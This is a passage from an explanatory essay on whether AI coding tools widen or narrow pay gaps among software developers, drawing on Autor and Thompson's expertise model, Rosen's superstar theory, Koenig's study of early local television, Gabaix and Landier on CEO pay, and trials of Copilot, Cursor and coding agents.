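Suppose I is 0.4. A worker with expertise of 0.2 now has effective expertise of 0.4, because machines cover the difference. Rule A in the five-developer example also lifted weaker developers to the AI model's level, and they were paid for it. Here, the lifted workers gain no advantage over anyone else, because in every job whose hardest task is at 0.4 or below, only the generic tasks are left for people, and anyone can do those. Workers move between these jobs until the jobs all pay the same, so someone at 0.39 who trained for years earns the same as someone at 0.05. Above 0.4, each worker takes the most demanding job they qualify for, and more demanding jobs pay more.

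When automation advances from 0.4 to 0.5, a job whose hardest task was at 0.45 opens to everybody. Its pay drops to the common wage, and its headcount jumps as less expert people come in. Further advances then gradually draw workers out of it again. The job at 0.7 pays more than before, because machines do more of its easier tasks and its holder can concentrate on the rest. The common wage also rises because the economy produces more. In the model, automation always raises total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

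This is a formal version of Herrengt's rising bar, but people on both sides of the bar do better. Those below it keep a job, though one that anybody could do. Those above it gain every time the machines improve, until the machines can do the hardest task in their job. Under Rule B, the best developer's pay fell as the AI model got better, because employers paid only for how much better the developer was than the AI. In Autor and Thompson's model, the person and the machine do different parts of the same job, so a better machine makes the person more productive.

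The optimism assumes that machines are productive enough and that customers respond to cheaper output by buying a lot more of it. The model also assumes that automation always moves from easy tasks to hard ones, but in the stockroom, software took the hard tasks and left the easy ones. Autor and Thompson say the general framework allows tasks to be automated in any order, and in their data they let the order differ between occupations.

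### The evidence from 303 occupations

To test these ideas, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each task takes by looking at the words in the job descriptions. Experts tend to use words that are rare in ordinary writing and turn up mostly in one field. For example, a reader who sees "elasticity" can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it could appear in any field, so it counts for less. A task's score is the average score of its words, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks. Autor and Thompson corrected some of the odder results with a list of 3,000 words that most ten-year-olds know.

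The method's scores track pay. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and about 31% more in 2018. Part of this gap reflects education and broad type of work. After allowing for both, the gap was about 7% in 1980 and 12% in 2018.

The score is least reliable where expert work is described in plain words. For example, it rates devising procedures for the physical testing of materials, a task physicists do, as less expert than the average task. Autor and Thompson warn that this happens often in science and engineering, where descriptions rely on words like "test", "develop" and "analyze". Much of a software developer's work could be described in the same way, so the score may be particularly unreliable for developers.

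Autor and Thompson then compared the official task lists for 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone and which were new. File clerks, for example, no longer used a keypunch to put data on cards, but had started entering data into computer systems. From these lists, they measured how expertise and the number of tasks had changed in each of 303 occupations, and compared those changes with pay and employment from 1980 to 2018.

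| Change in an occupation | Predicted pay | Predicted employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | up about 1.8% | down about 5% |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | up about 3.3% | up about 14% |

Each row shows the effect of one change with the other held constant, comparing occupations within the same broad type of work. Adding tasks raises both pay and employment, as an increase in demand would. Requiring more expertise raises pay but lowers employment, as we would expect if fewer people qualify.

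The relationships are statistically solid, but the change in expertise alone accounts for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2% of the variation in employment growth. The data are also an imperfect test of the model, because they measure the average difficulty of all the tasks on the list, while the model is about the expertise requirement, meaning the hardest task that people still have to do.

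These are correlations, and occupations gain and lose tasks for many reasons. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how the average expertise of each occupation in 1977 would have changed if all its routine tasks had disappeared. Pay later rose in occupations with a predicted gain in expertise and fell in those with a predicted loss. This is good evidence for the theory's claim about pay, and it helps explain why pay rose in some routine jobs and fell in others.

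The evidence on employment is weaker. In the same test, the effect on employment is close to zero until Autor and Thompson remove four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. Without them, the effect is clear and has the predicted sign. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that these four occupations run counter to their model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks machines cannot do. The exceptions are relevant to developers because an occupation can lose nearly all of its tasks.

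The number of bookkeepers might also have fallen simply because software made each of them so productive that firms needed fewer. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assumption, but they accept it as a plausible alternative. They also could not tell with confidence how much of the change in an occupation's pay came from paying the same people differently and how much came from a change in who did the work.

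Taxi drivers lost their expert task when satellite navigation made detailed knowledge of local streets much less valuable. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says this led to lower wages and many more drivers. Thompson gives no figures, and ride-hailing apps also changed the business, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

The direction can also reverse within one occupation. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe how inventory systems took over most of the thinking in warehouse work at companies like Amazon, which hired huge numbers of people to do the rest. Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots. The remaining jobs may be more technical, better paid and much harder to get.

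### Was writing code the hard part?

The model cannot explain pay gaps between people who do the same job. In it, everyone who qualifies for an occupation produces the same amount there and earns the same wage, so the 90/10 ratio within any occupation is always 1. It treats two senior developers with the same title as identical, even if only one of them would notice a badly chosen data model. It can explain why pay gaps between occupations widen, so it applies to developers only if we divide them into separate jobs.

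Autor and Thompson treat junior and senior engineers separately. For a senior engineer, boilerplate code, syntax and routine debugging are the easy part of the job. When AI takes them over, the engineer spends more time on design and difficult problems, and pay should rise. For a junior, writing code that works was the expert part of the job and the main reason to be hired. Autor and Thompson predict that entry-level pay will fall, and think employment may grow as people come in who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

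Like Herrengt, Autor and Thompson expect the gap between strong and weak developers to widen. But Herrengt expects weak developers to be paid less or lose their jobs, while in Autor and Thompson's framework lower pay comes with easier entry, as it did for the stock clerks. If Autor and Thompson are right, many more people could earn a modest living by making software, and fewer of them would be engineers in the traditional sense.

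Like Phoenix, Autor and Thompson worry about where future senior workers will come from. They answer that other professions train beginners outside ordinary jobs, through medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators. Some of these are unpaid and some charge the trainee, so they might restore the route to senior jobs without making it equally open to everyone.

Whether coding was the hard part also depends on whether we mean programmers, who mostly work to other people's specifications, or software engineers. For programmers, writing code is presumably the expert task, so the framework predicts lower pay and more programmers. Yet programming has been shrinking as an occupation. Some of that decline probably has nothing to do with AI, but the pattern looks more like a loss of work than easier entry into the occupation. For software engineers, writing code may well have been the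 easier part, in which case the framework predicts higher pay and fewer engineers relative to other occupations, unless the engineers also take on new tasks.

The bookkeepers' experience may not carry over to engineers. Older software could do only what somebody could spell out in advance, so judgement mostly stayed with people. AI learns from examples and can pick up skills that nobody has managed to write down. Design decisions may be the expert part of a senior engineer's job today, but a later model might be able to make them. The engineer would then, like the stock clerk, lose the expert part of the job to automation.

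Putting the two effects together gives four patterns to look for in the records of developers' pay and employment:

| What AI does to the job | Pay | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the easier tasks and leaves the harder ones | up | down |
| Takes the harder tasks and leaves the easier ones | down | up |
| Reduces the number of tasks without changing their average difficulty | down | down |
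| Adds tasks without changing their average difficulty | up | up |

All four are relative to other occupations, and real changes will usually mix them. Junior developers are the most useful group to watch. If their pay falls while more of them find work, AI has probably made the job easier to enter. If pay and hiring fall together, employers want less junior work done, which is much closer to what Herrengt expects.

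## Entertainers after television

Autor and Thompson's model doesn't allow for pay gaps between people in the same job. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), Sherwin Rosen tried to explain the most extreme of these gaps, where a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are nearly as good earn very little. He argued that this can happen when buyers won't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one, and when one performer can serve many buyers at little extra cost.

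Suppose a town has two comedians and 1,000 people who want to see one of them on a Saturday night. Everybody finds the same comedian slightly funnier and would pay 50 cents more for that show. Each comedian plays a hall with 500 seats, so the better one can't seat everyone. If the weaker comedian charges $5 a ticket, the better one can charge $5.50 and both halls will still fill, so the better comedian takes in 10% more.

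Now suppose both comedians can broadcast to any number of people at no extra cost. The better one can serve everyone, so the weaker one has to cut prices to keep an audience. But even if the weaker one's show is free, nobody watches it when the better show costs less than 50 cents. The better comedian therefore charges just under 50 cents and gets the whole audience.

| | Better comedian's takings | Weaker comedian's takings |
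|---|---|---|
| Two halls with 500 seats each | $2,750 | $2,500 |
| Broadcast to 1,000 people | $500 | $0 |
| Broadcast to 100,000 people | $50,000 | $0 |
| Broadcast to 1 million people | $500,000 | $0 |

Both comedians are as funny as before, but the better one now earns the value of a small advantage multiplied by the size of the audience. That is less than before if the audience is below 5,500 and far more if it is a million. The example is harsher than real life, because tastes differ and weaker performers usually keep some of their fans.

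Rosen believed that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their earnings suggest. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disputes the link between success and talent. If people like to watch what their friends are talking about, for example, an early lead in popularity can keep growing without any advantage in skill. Either mechanism can produce huge pay gaps, but getting better at the work is more likely to make someone a star under Rosen's than under Adler's.

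### Local television as an experiment

Rosen's theory is hard to test by comparing talent with pay, because nobody has a good numerical measure of talent. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig 2021; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2023) instead examines what happened when performers could suddenly reach many more people.

Before television, successful American entertainers typically played to a few hundred people at a time. The first stations had to film live and near their antennas, because there was no videotape and pictures relayed from elsewhere were poor. A new station so gave local performers a much larger audience, while performers elsewhere still had only theatres. According to Koenig's conference summary of the study, a station nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers.

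The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed the stations, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population, so it is less likely that stations simply went wherever entertainers were already doing well. In 1948 the FCC found an error in its model for preventing interference between stations, and it froze new licences for four years. Some places that were next in line missed out almost by accident, which made them a useful comparison group.

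Koenig used census records from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets, which cover the mainland United States. The study compares changes in entertainers' pay in places that gained a television station with changes over the same years in places that did not. The pay levels in this table are relative to all American workers, so an entertainer in the top row earned more than 99% of them.

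| Position in the US pay distribution | Effect of a local station on the share of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Doubled, from about 4% to 8% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up by about half, but possibly no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Up slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Down |
| Bottom quarter | Up |

The gains were concentrated among the highest-paid entertainers. Pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20% on top of general wage growth, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 35%. The top 1% of entertainers increased their share of all entertainers' pay by about 57%, and the top 10% by about 26%. These share estimates are less certain than the results in the table, because the census capped the highest recorded wages and Koenig had to estimate the missing part. When the comparison includes only places that got stations and places where the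 freeze blocked them, the top 1% share rises by about 38%.

Entertainers could lose work wherever people could watch television, even in places without a studio. Employment among entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that received a signal, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. König's earlier article on the research, *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages* (2020), reported that spending at county fairs fell by 5%. Live shows that competed directly with television suffered most.

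Several checks suggest that television caused the changes at the top. Top entertainers' pay did not grow similarly in places where the freeze blocked a station. Doctors, engineers and managers in places that got stations saw no such growth either, so a local boom is an unlikely explanation. Entertainers moving between cities could account for at most a quarter of the effect. Television also seems to have rewarded people who were already successful, since about 60% of later television stars had been in the top tenth of earners in 1940.

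The most convincing evidence is that the effect disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and filming moved from local studios to national centres. By 1970, places that had once had their own local stars looked much like everywhere else again. The move to a larger market could ruin the stars that local television had created. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on the Los Angeles station KTLA, tried to become famous nationally and failed. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the openings of shopping malls.

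Competition between employers also mattered. The share of entertainers in the national top 1% rose by less than one percentage point in places with only one station, and by about nine points more where stations competed, although that second estimate is rough. A bigger audience made stars more valuable to a station, and stars could get more of that value as pay when another station was ready to hire them.

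### Why a slightly better manager can earn six times as much

People without an audience can also benefit from scale. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) applies Rosen's idea to chief executives, whose decisions affect a whole company. In the paper's basic model, a manager with talent T adds C × S × T to the value of a firm of size S, where C measures how much talent matters. The same improvement in talent is therefore worth ten times as much to a firm ten times the size. The largest firms can outbid the others, so they hire the best managers.

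Gabaix and Landier ranked American firms by size and compared the best chief executive with number 250. In their data, firm number 250 was worth $25 billion, and median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. In their model, borrowing the best chief executive for a year at no extra cost would raise that firm's value by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the best chief executive would earn 530% more than number 250, or about $52.5 million in total.

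Firm number 250 would lose money by paying an extra $44 million for an improvement worth $4 million. At a firm worth $1 trillion, the same 0.016% improvement is worth about $160 million, so the extra pay is a bargain. The bigger firm also doesn't have to pay its manager the whole $160 million, only enough to stop slightly smaller firms from hiring the manager away. Those firms have to outbid still smaller ones in turn, and the small increases add up to a large gap by the top of the ranking. Most of that gap comes from firm size, which multiplies a difference in talent that would barely matter at a smaller firm.

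The 530% figure depends on the largest firm being 250 times as big as number 250. That would have made it worth $6.25 trillion, far more than any real company at the time, so the figure is better as an illustration than as an estimate of anyone's salary. The finding that talent differs so little is more reliable. If firm number 250 decides not to pay an extra $25 million for a better chief executive, it presumably expects to gain less than that amount, which is 0.1% of its value. But this reasoning relies on what boards believe about talent, and they may be wrong.

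The model also predicts that pay rises more when all firms grow than when only one does. In any given year, a firm eight times as large as another pays its chief executive only about twice as much. But if every firm becomes eight times as large, every chief executive's pay rises eightfold, because all the bidders can offer more. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American firms and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat (2013), in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that the two also moved together through the financial crisis. Firm value fell 17% and pay fell 28% between 2007 and 2009, then firm value rose 19% and pay rose 22% by 2011.

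The model does worse before 1970. Executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, a puzzle that Gabaix and Landier say their basic model cannot explain. Critics also argue that chief executives have too much influence over their own pay. The Economic Policy Institute, in *CEO and worker pay in 2015*, argued that paying them less would not harm output or employment. Gabaix and Landier found that companies whose shareholders had much less control over managers paid their chief executives only about 11% more, but the measure of control was noisy.

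This criticism applies less to developers, who rarely have much say over the committee that sets their pay. Another result of Gabaix and Landier's model may be more relevant to them. If a tenth of firms decided to pay twice as much as others of their size, pay in the model would roughly double at all firms, because the rest would have to compete for the same people. A few rich companies that strongly believe in star developers could therefore raise top pay at many other companies, even if they were wrong about how much the stars contribute.

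### Does software meet the conditions?

Software meets Rosen's condition about scale better than a theatre does, because copying code costs almost nothing. A developer who raises a product's revenue by 0.1% adds $10 million a year if the product has $10 billion in annual revenue, but only $10,000 if it has $10 million. We should therefore expect the largest rewards at companies whose products have the most users.

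But much software serves a single employer. A wholesaler's stock-keeping system may be excellent, but its audience is closer in size to the comedian's 500 seats than to a television audience. Its developer could still become a star by moving to a bigger company, if that company could tell how good the developer was.

The condition about substitutes is harder to judge. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig explained that superstar effects disappear when two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person. An employer could then hire the two instead, which limits how much more the very good person can earn. Two mediocre comedians clearly can't replace a very good one, since two dull shows don't entertain an audience as much as one funny show.

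Design decisions resemble comedy in this respect more than routine implementation does, so the superstar theory fits them much better. Three ordinary developers can probably build a set of web forms as well as one excellent developer can, and perhaps sooner. But together they might not choose a better data model than the excellent developer would, and adding a fourth person might lengthen the discussion without improving the decision. König also expects weaker superstar effects where people can learn the necessary skills, as they can with many programming skills.

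Teamwork also makes it harder to compare software engineers with entertainers. Users of an app seldom know which developer made it fast, whereas viewers know which comedian they are watching. Teamwork by itself doesn't rule out a superstar effect, because when Gabaix and Landier extend their model to several executives at one firm, the best people still gather at the largest firms. But the extension assumes that each executive adds value independently of the others, which is rarely true of developers. A brilliant developer who spends the day fixing colleagues' changes adds less value than the same person would on a careful team. When outsiders can't tell who contributed what, rival employers also don't know whom to bid for, and Koenig's results suggest that stars need those bids to earn high pay.

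AI also differs from television because software could already reach millions of people, whereas television gave performers a larger audience. Coding agents mainly affect how much one developer can build, so they could produce a superstar effect if they let the best developers take over work that used to need many others. The evidence so far points to a much smaller change than television brought. In Chen and Stratton's data, agents raised completed work by 12% at most, while local television nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers. Better agents could have a larger effect, especially if checking their work becomes faster.

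AI models fit Rosen's conditions better than most developers do. A model can serve millions of customers at low extra cost, and several weaker models may not replace the best one on a difficult task. The people who build the models, such as researchers at the leading AI labs, may therefore be better candidates for superstar pay than the developers who use them. In the comedian example, the better performer could charge only for the advantage over the next-best show. If an employer's next-best option is now an AI model, the result is close to Rule B in the five-developer example, with the number of users as the multiplier. A developer at a company with a billion users might earn a fortune from a small advantage over the model, for as long as that advantage lasted.

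## Experiments with AI coding tools

AI will widen the gap between the best developers and the rest only if it adds more to the best developers' work. Researchers have tested this by giving AI tools to some developers and not others, or by comparing developers' output before and after they started using one. Early trials mostly found larger gains for less experienced developers, which would bring their output closer to that of senior developers. Later studies have produced conflicting results.

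### The first trials of Copilot

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave the original GitHub Copilot to 45 of the programmers, chosen at random. The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 56%. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%.

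Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more. Each extra year of experience was associated with about eight fewer minutes saved, but this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). People who programmed for more hours a day also saved more time, though they are not obviously less skilled. The task, writing a simple web server, suited the tool because the internet has many examples for a model to learn from and participants did not have to fit their code into an existing project.

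*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials that three companies ran on their own staff, in conditions closer to ordinary work. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers from September 2022. Accenture ran a similar trial with 320 developers in Southeast Asia in 2023, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave its developers access in random order over several weeks that autumn. Across all three, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. This estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 6% to 46%.

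Only Microsoft's records included job level and hiring date. Recent hires and people in junior posts completed significantly more work with Copilot, while longer-serving and senior developers did not. This is the best evidence that assistants narrow gaps, and it agrees with the call-centre study. Low uptake weakens it, however, since only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure rose to 42.5% only after the company sent reminders months later. Senior people also spend more of their time on work that pull request counts don't measure.

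### Experienced developers on familiar code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR that included only experts. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and models from early 2025.

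The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

The trial included no beginners, so it cannot directly show who gains more. But AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and reported that it missed things they had learned about the project over the years. This fits the Copilot trials, where AI added least for people who already knew the most. Becker and colleagues warn that such comparisons within a small sample are speculative. The developers' knowledge was also mostly about one project, and a developer who changes jobs leaves much of that knowledge behind.

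METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many of them were using agents. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One of them finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

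METR says it is probably missing data on the most active AI users. If those users are also the strongest developers, a trial like this would miss much of the widening that Herrengt predicts. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an average speedup of 6%, with 25% for the developer who gained most. Differences of that size would widen the gap only if the biggest gains went to developers who were already ahead.

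Asking developers how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work. METR suspects this is because its staff remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

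### Senior developers on GitHub

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti et al. (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Cui and colleagues. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million code changes that about 160,000 developers made on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. They then compared each American developer's output in quarters with more and less AI use.

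By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who went from no AI to that level made an estimated 3.6% more code changes per quarter. Senior developers accounted for all of this gain, making 6.2% more changes, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant benefit. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI more, for 37% of their code compared with 27% for the most experienced users.

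Newcomers used the AI tools more than senior developers did but got less out of them. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues think senior developers may be quicker to understand AI's code and spot the mistakes in it. In an earlier version of the study (2025), they had suggested that newcomers' heavier use would narrow the gap if everything else was equal.

Differences in method might explain why these results conflict with Microsoft's. Microsoft offered Copilot to developers chosen at random, whereas the developers on GitHub chose when to use AI and may have used it more in quarters when they were busier anyway. The developers also differed, since juniors at Microsoft had passed a demanding interview and had colleagues to check their code, while beginners on open-source projects may have had neither advantage. The difference between assistants and agents cannot explain the conflict, because both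 sets of results come from before agents were in practical use. The Microsoft trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but its juniors all worked at one selective company.

### When AI does the whole task

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the early trials mostly tested assistants rather than agents. Working with an agent means describing a task well and judging the result, and experience may help more with those skills than with typing code.

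Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way of generating code. RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, gives the main results. Sarkar compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. The number of code changes merged each week rose by 39%, and developers did not undo significantly more of them over the next six months. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code about 6% more often, after controlling for role, seniority and sector. With autocomplete, less experienced developers had accepted more.

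According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, experienced developers also wrote more plans before coding. So they may accept more code because they give the agent better instructions. They may also be better at recognising good code, or less strict about what they accept. The results suggest that experience helps people work with agents, but an acceptance rate does not measure how much anyone produces.

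Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output more directly in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study of 100,000 GitHub developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI. The table shows how much the number of commits (saved code changes) had grown about six months after adoption.

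| Developers, by how active they were before | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

The least active developers gained the most in percentage terms from every kind of tool, including agents. With agents that worked alongside them, however, the most active developers gained more commits. Before adopting such an agent, the least active quarter averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active quarter 20.7. Applying the percentage gains raises these to roughly 1.3 and 33.5. The ratio between the groups halves, from about 52 to 26, but the difference grows from about 20 commits a week to 32. An employer deciding where an agent is worth paying for might care more about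 13 extra commits a week from a very active developer than about one extra from a developer who commits little.

Activity is also a poor measure of skill. An excellent developer whose employer keeps its code private might barely appear in public GitHub data. Demirer and colleagues find one hint that skill matters. Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code, compared with 43% among those who adopted GitHub's own agent. The researchers suggest that Claude Code may have attracted more sophisticated programmers, who would gain more from any tool, but they cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of its users.

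*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 59 computer science students at two American colleges used either an agent or a chatbot to write a program and then extend it. The students with agents were productive, and the agent masked differences in their background skills. But they understood the code less well, which made it harder for them to extend. A trial that ended after the first task would have made agents look like a simple way to help weaker programmers catch up.

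Averages can also hide very large gains by a few people. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used three AI models to estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's work was estimated to equal more than 24 hours of this unaided work. Nobody checked these estimates by doing the work by hand, and people who help to build a coding agent are presumably better than most engineers at using one. Still, such an advantage could produce a superstar effect if it lasted and the code was valuable.

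*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants published in November, found a trend but no clear consensus among the six papers that discuss the effect of developers' experience. There is more agreement that experience with the AI tools themselves mostly helps and that gains are smaller on complex tasks. If practice with the tools matters a lot, some of the differences between developers may shrink as everyone gets used to agents.

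### Advice and delegation

The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs use a model to explain why assistants and agents might have opposite effects. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can work on its own helps the most knowledgeable.

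Suppose a developer gets ten problems a day, ranked from easiest to hardest. A junior can solve the five easiest, an AI model can solve seven and a senior can solve nine. If the AI only gives advice, the junior can now solve seven. The senior still solves nine, because the AI can solve only problems that the senior can already solve. The senior's lead falls from four problems to two.

Now suppose the AI can work alone, on as many problems as the firm has. Given 30 problems of the same mix, it solves 21 and leaves the nine hardest. The senior can solve six of those, and the junior can't solve any. Before, the senior spent most of the day on problems the AI can now solve, and solved only two that it can't. The senior now solves three times as many hard problems, while the junior adds nothing to what the AI does alone. In terms of the earlier pay rules, advice works roughly like Rule A and delegation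 like Rule B.

The example assumes that the AI can identify the nine problems it has failed to solve. If it returns 30 confident answers and nine are wrong, somebody has to check all 30. That could take the senior's whole day, much as it does for the reviewer in Herrengt's essay. The senior's advantage then depends more on how quickly a person can check the AI's work than on how many problems the AI can attempt.

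The evidence only partly fits the model. The Copilot trials found that advice helped juniors most, and Sarkar found that experienced people accept more of an agent's code. But Daniotti et al. found that senior developers gained more even before agents, and Demirer et al. found that agents gave the largest percentage gains to the least active developers. One reason may be that real tools don't divide neatly into the two types. A beginner can ask an agent to explain code, and the agents of 2025 still needed a lot of supervision. If the model is right, the advantage should shift towards stronger developers as agents need less supervision.

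### What learners may lose

A tool that helps beginners produce more now could leave them less skilled later. Anthropic researchers tested this with 52 mostly junior engineers learning an unfamiliar code library. Some could use an AI assistant, while the others had only web search and documentation. According to the blog ClawdBytes (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a test of reading code, debugging and general concepts, and did not finish significantly faster.

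The trade publication ITPro reports that some participants generated code and then figured out for themselves how it worked, while others asked the AI to explain what it had written. Both groups took longer but understood more. A firm that rewards juniors for speed would discourage these habits.

One test on one library can't show what happens over a career, and developers may not need to remember details that an AI can always look up. Weaker debugging skills would matter more, because debugging is a large part of checking an agent's work. An essay from the think tank Brookings raises the same concern about a whole generation of workers. Phoenix worried that juniors would not get the jobs in which people learn judgement. The Anthropic experiment suggests that they might get those jobs and still learn less. Developers who trained before AI would then have an advantage that younger colleagues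 would struggle to match. That could raise the experienced developers' pay, even if AI had at first made the two groups' output more equal.

### From faster tasks to wages

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) uses a model of the whole American labour market to estimate how AI might affect wages. In the model, AI can change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at the task, automation gives it to a machine, and simplification lowers the skill it requires.

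Augmenting, automating and simplifying a task have very different effects on pay gaps. Suppose a skilled worker completes ten units of a task in an hour and a less skilled worker completes five. If AI augments the task and raises both workers' output by 20%, they complete twelve and six, and the skilled worker still produces twice as much. If AI automates the task, both spend their time on their remaining tasks. But if AI simplifies it, the less skilled worker might go from five units to eight while the skilled worker stays at ten, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.25. Something similar happened to the stock clerks Autor and Thompson describe, whose work became easy enough for many more people to do.

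Althoff and Reichardt estimated how people's skills affect their pay in different occupations, using a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. They then had language models rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task if progress was slow, moderate or rapid. They compared these ratings with expert assessments and experimental results. Finally, they simulated how workers would change occupations and learn new skills, and how wages would adjust.

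In the moderate scenario, the 90/10 ratio falls by 24% and average wages rise by 28%. Simplification causes most of the fall in the ratio, while augmentation and automation account for most of the rise in wages. These figures assume everybody uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to take it up. When Althoff and Reichardt include adoption costs, which are highest for those workers, the ratio falls by 15% and average wages rise by only 0.3%.

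None of this is an estimate for developers. The national 90/10 ratio could fall because clerks and shop assistants catch up with software engineers, even if pay gaps among the engineers grow. There is also less evidence for simplification in software than elsewhere. Althoff and Reichardt included it because less skilled workers gained more from AI in experiments, many of them with writers, consultants and call-centre staff. The same was true in the Copilot trials but not in the GitHub study by Daniotti et al., and Sarkar's results suggest that experienced developers may gain more from agents.

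Their method also applies to technology that raises the skill a task requires. This might describe developers better if agents take over routine coding and leave people to catch subtle mistakes. The model would then presumably predict wider gaps among them. When technology simplifies tasks instead, workers in the model have less reason to build their skills, so average skill falls over time. The Anthropic experiment would lead us to expect something similar.

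### Why more output may not mean more pay

Althoff and Reichardt assume that competition forces employers to pay workers the value of what they add. Even if this is true, the trials of coding tools measure hours, commits and pull requests, and employers still have to decide what those are worth. Daniotti et al. point out that AI may lower the market price of code, which would save customers money at programmers' expense.

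AI can raise juniors' output more than seniors' and still widen the pay gap if the price of routine work falls enough. Suppose a junior completes five routine tasks a week worth $200 each, and a senior completes five harder tasks worth $400 each, so they bring in $1,000 and $2,000. With AI, the junior completes seven tasks and the senior six. If prices stay the same, they bring in $1,400 and $2,400, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7. But if AI makes routine work so plentiful that its price halves, the junior brings in only $700, and the ratio rises to about 3.4. A trial that counted completed tasks would give the same result in both cases.

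Some early signs suggest that demand is not keeping up with supply. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The marketplaces don't cover software that companies build for their own use, and new apps may take longer than three months to find an audience. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that a developer who produces 26% more will bring in 26% more money.

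The company trials also included only people who already had jobs, so the Copilot results don't show how AI affects hiring. A firm that learns AI makes its juniors faster might hire more of them because each produces more for the same salary, or fewer because the ones it has can do all the work.

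## Developer hiring since 2022

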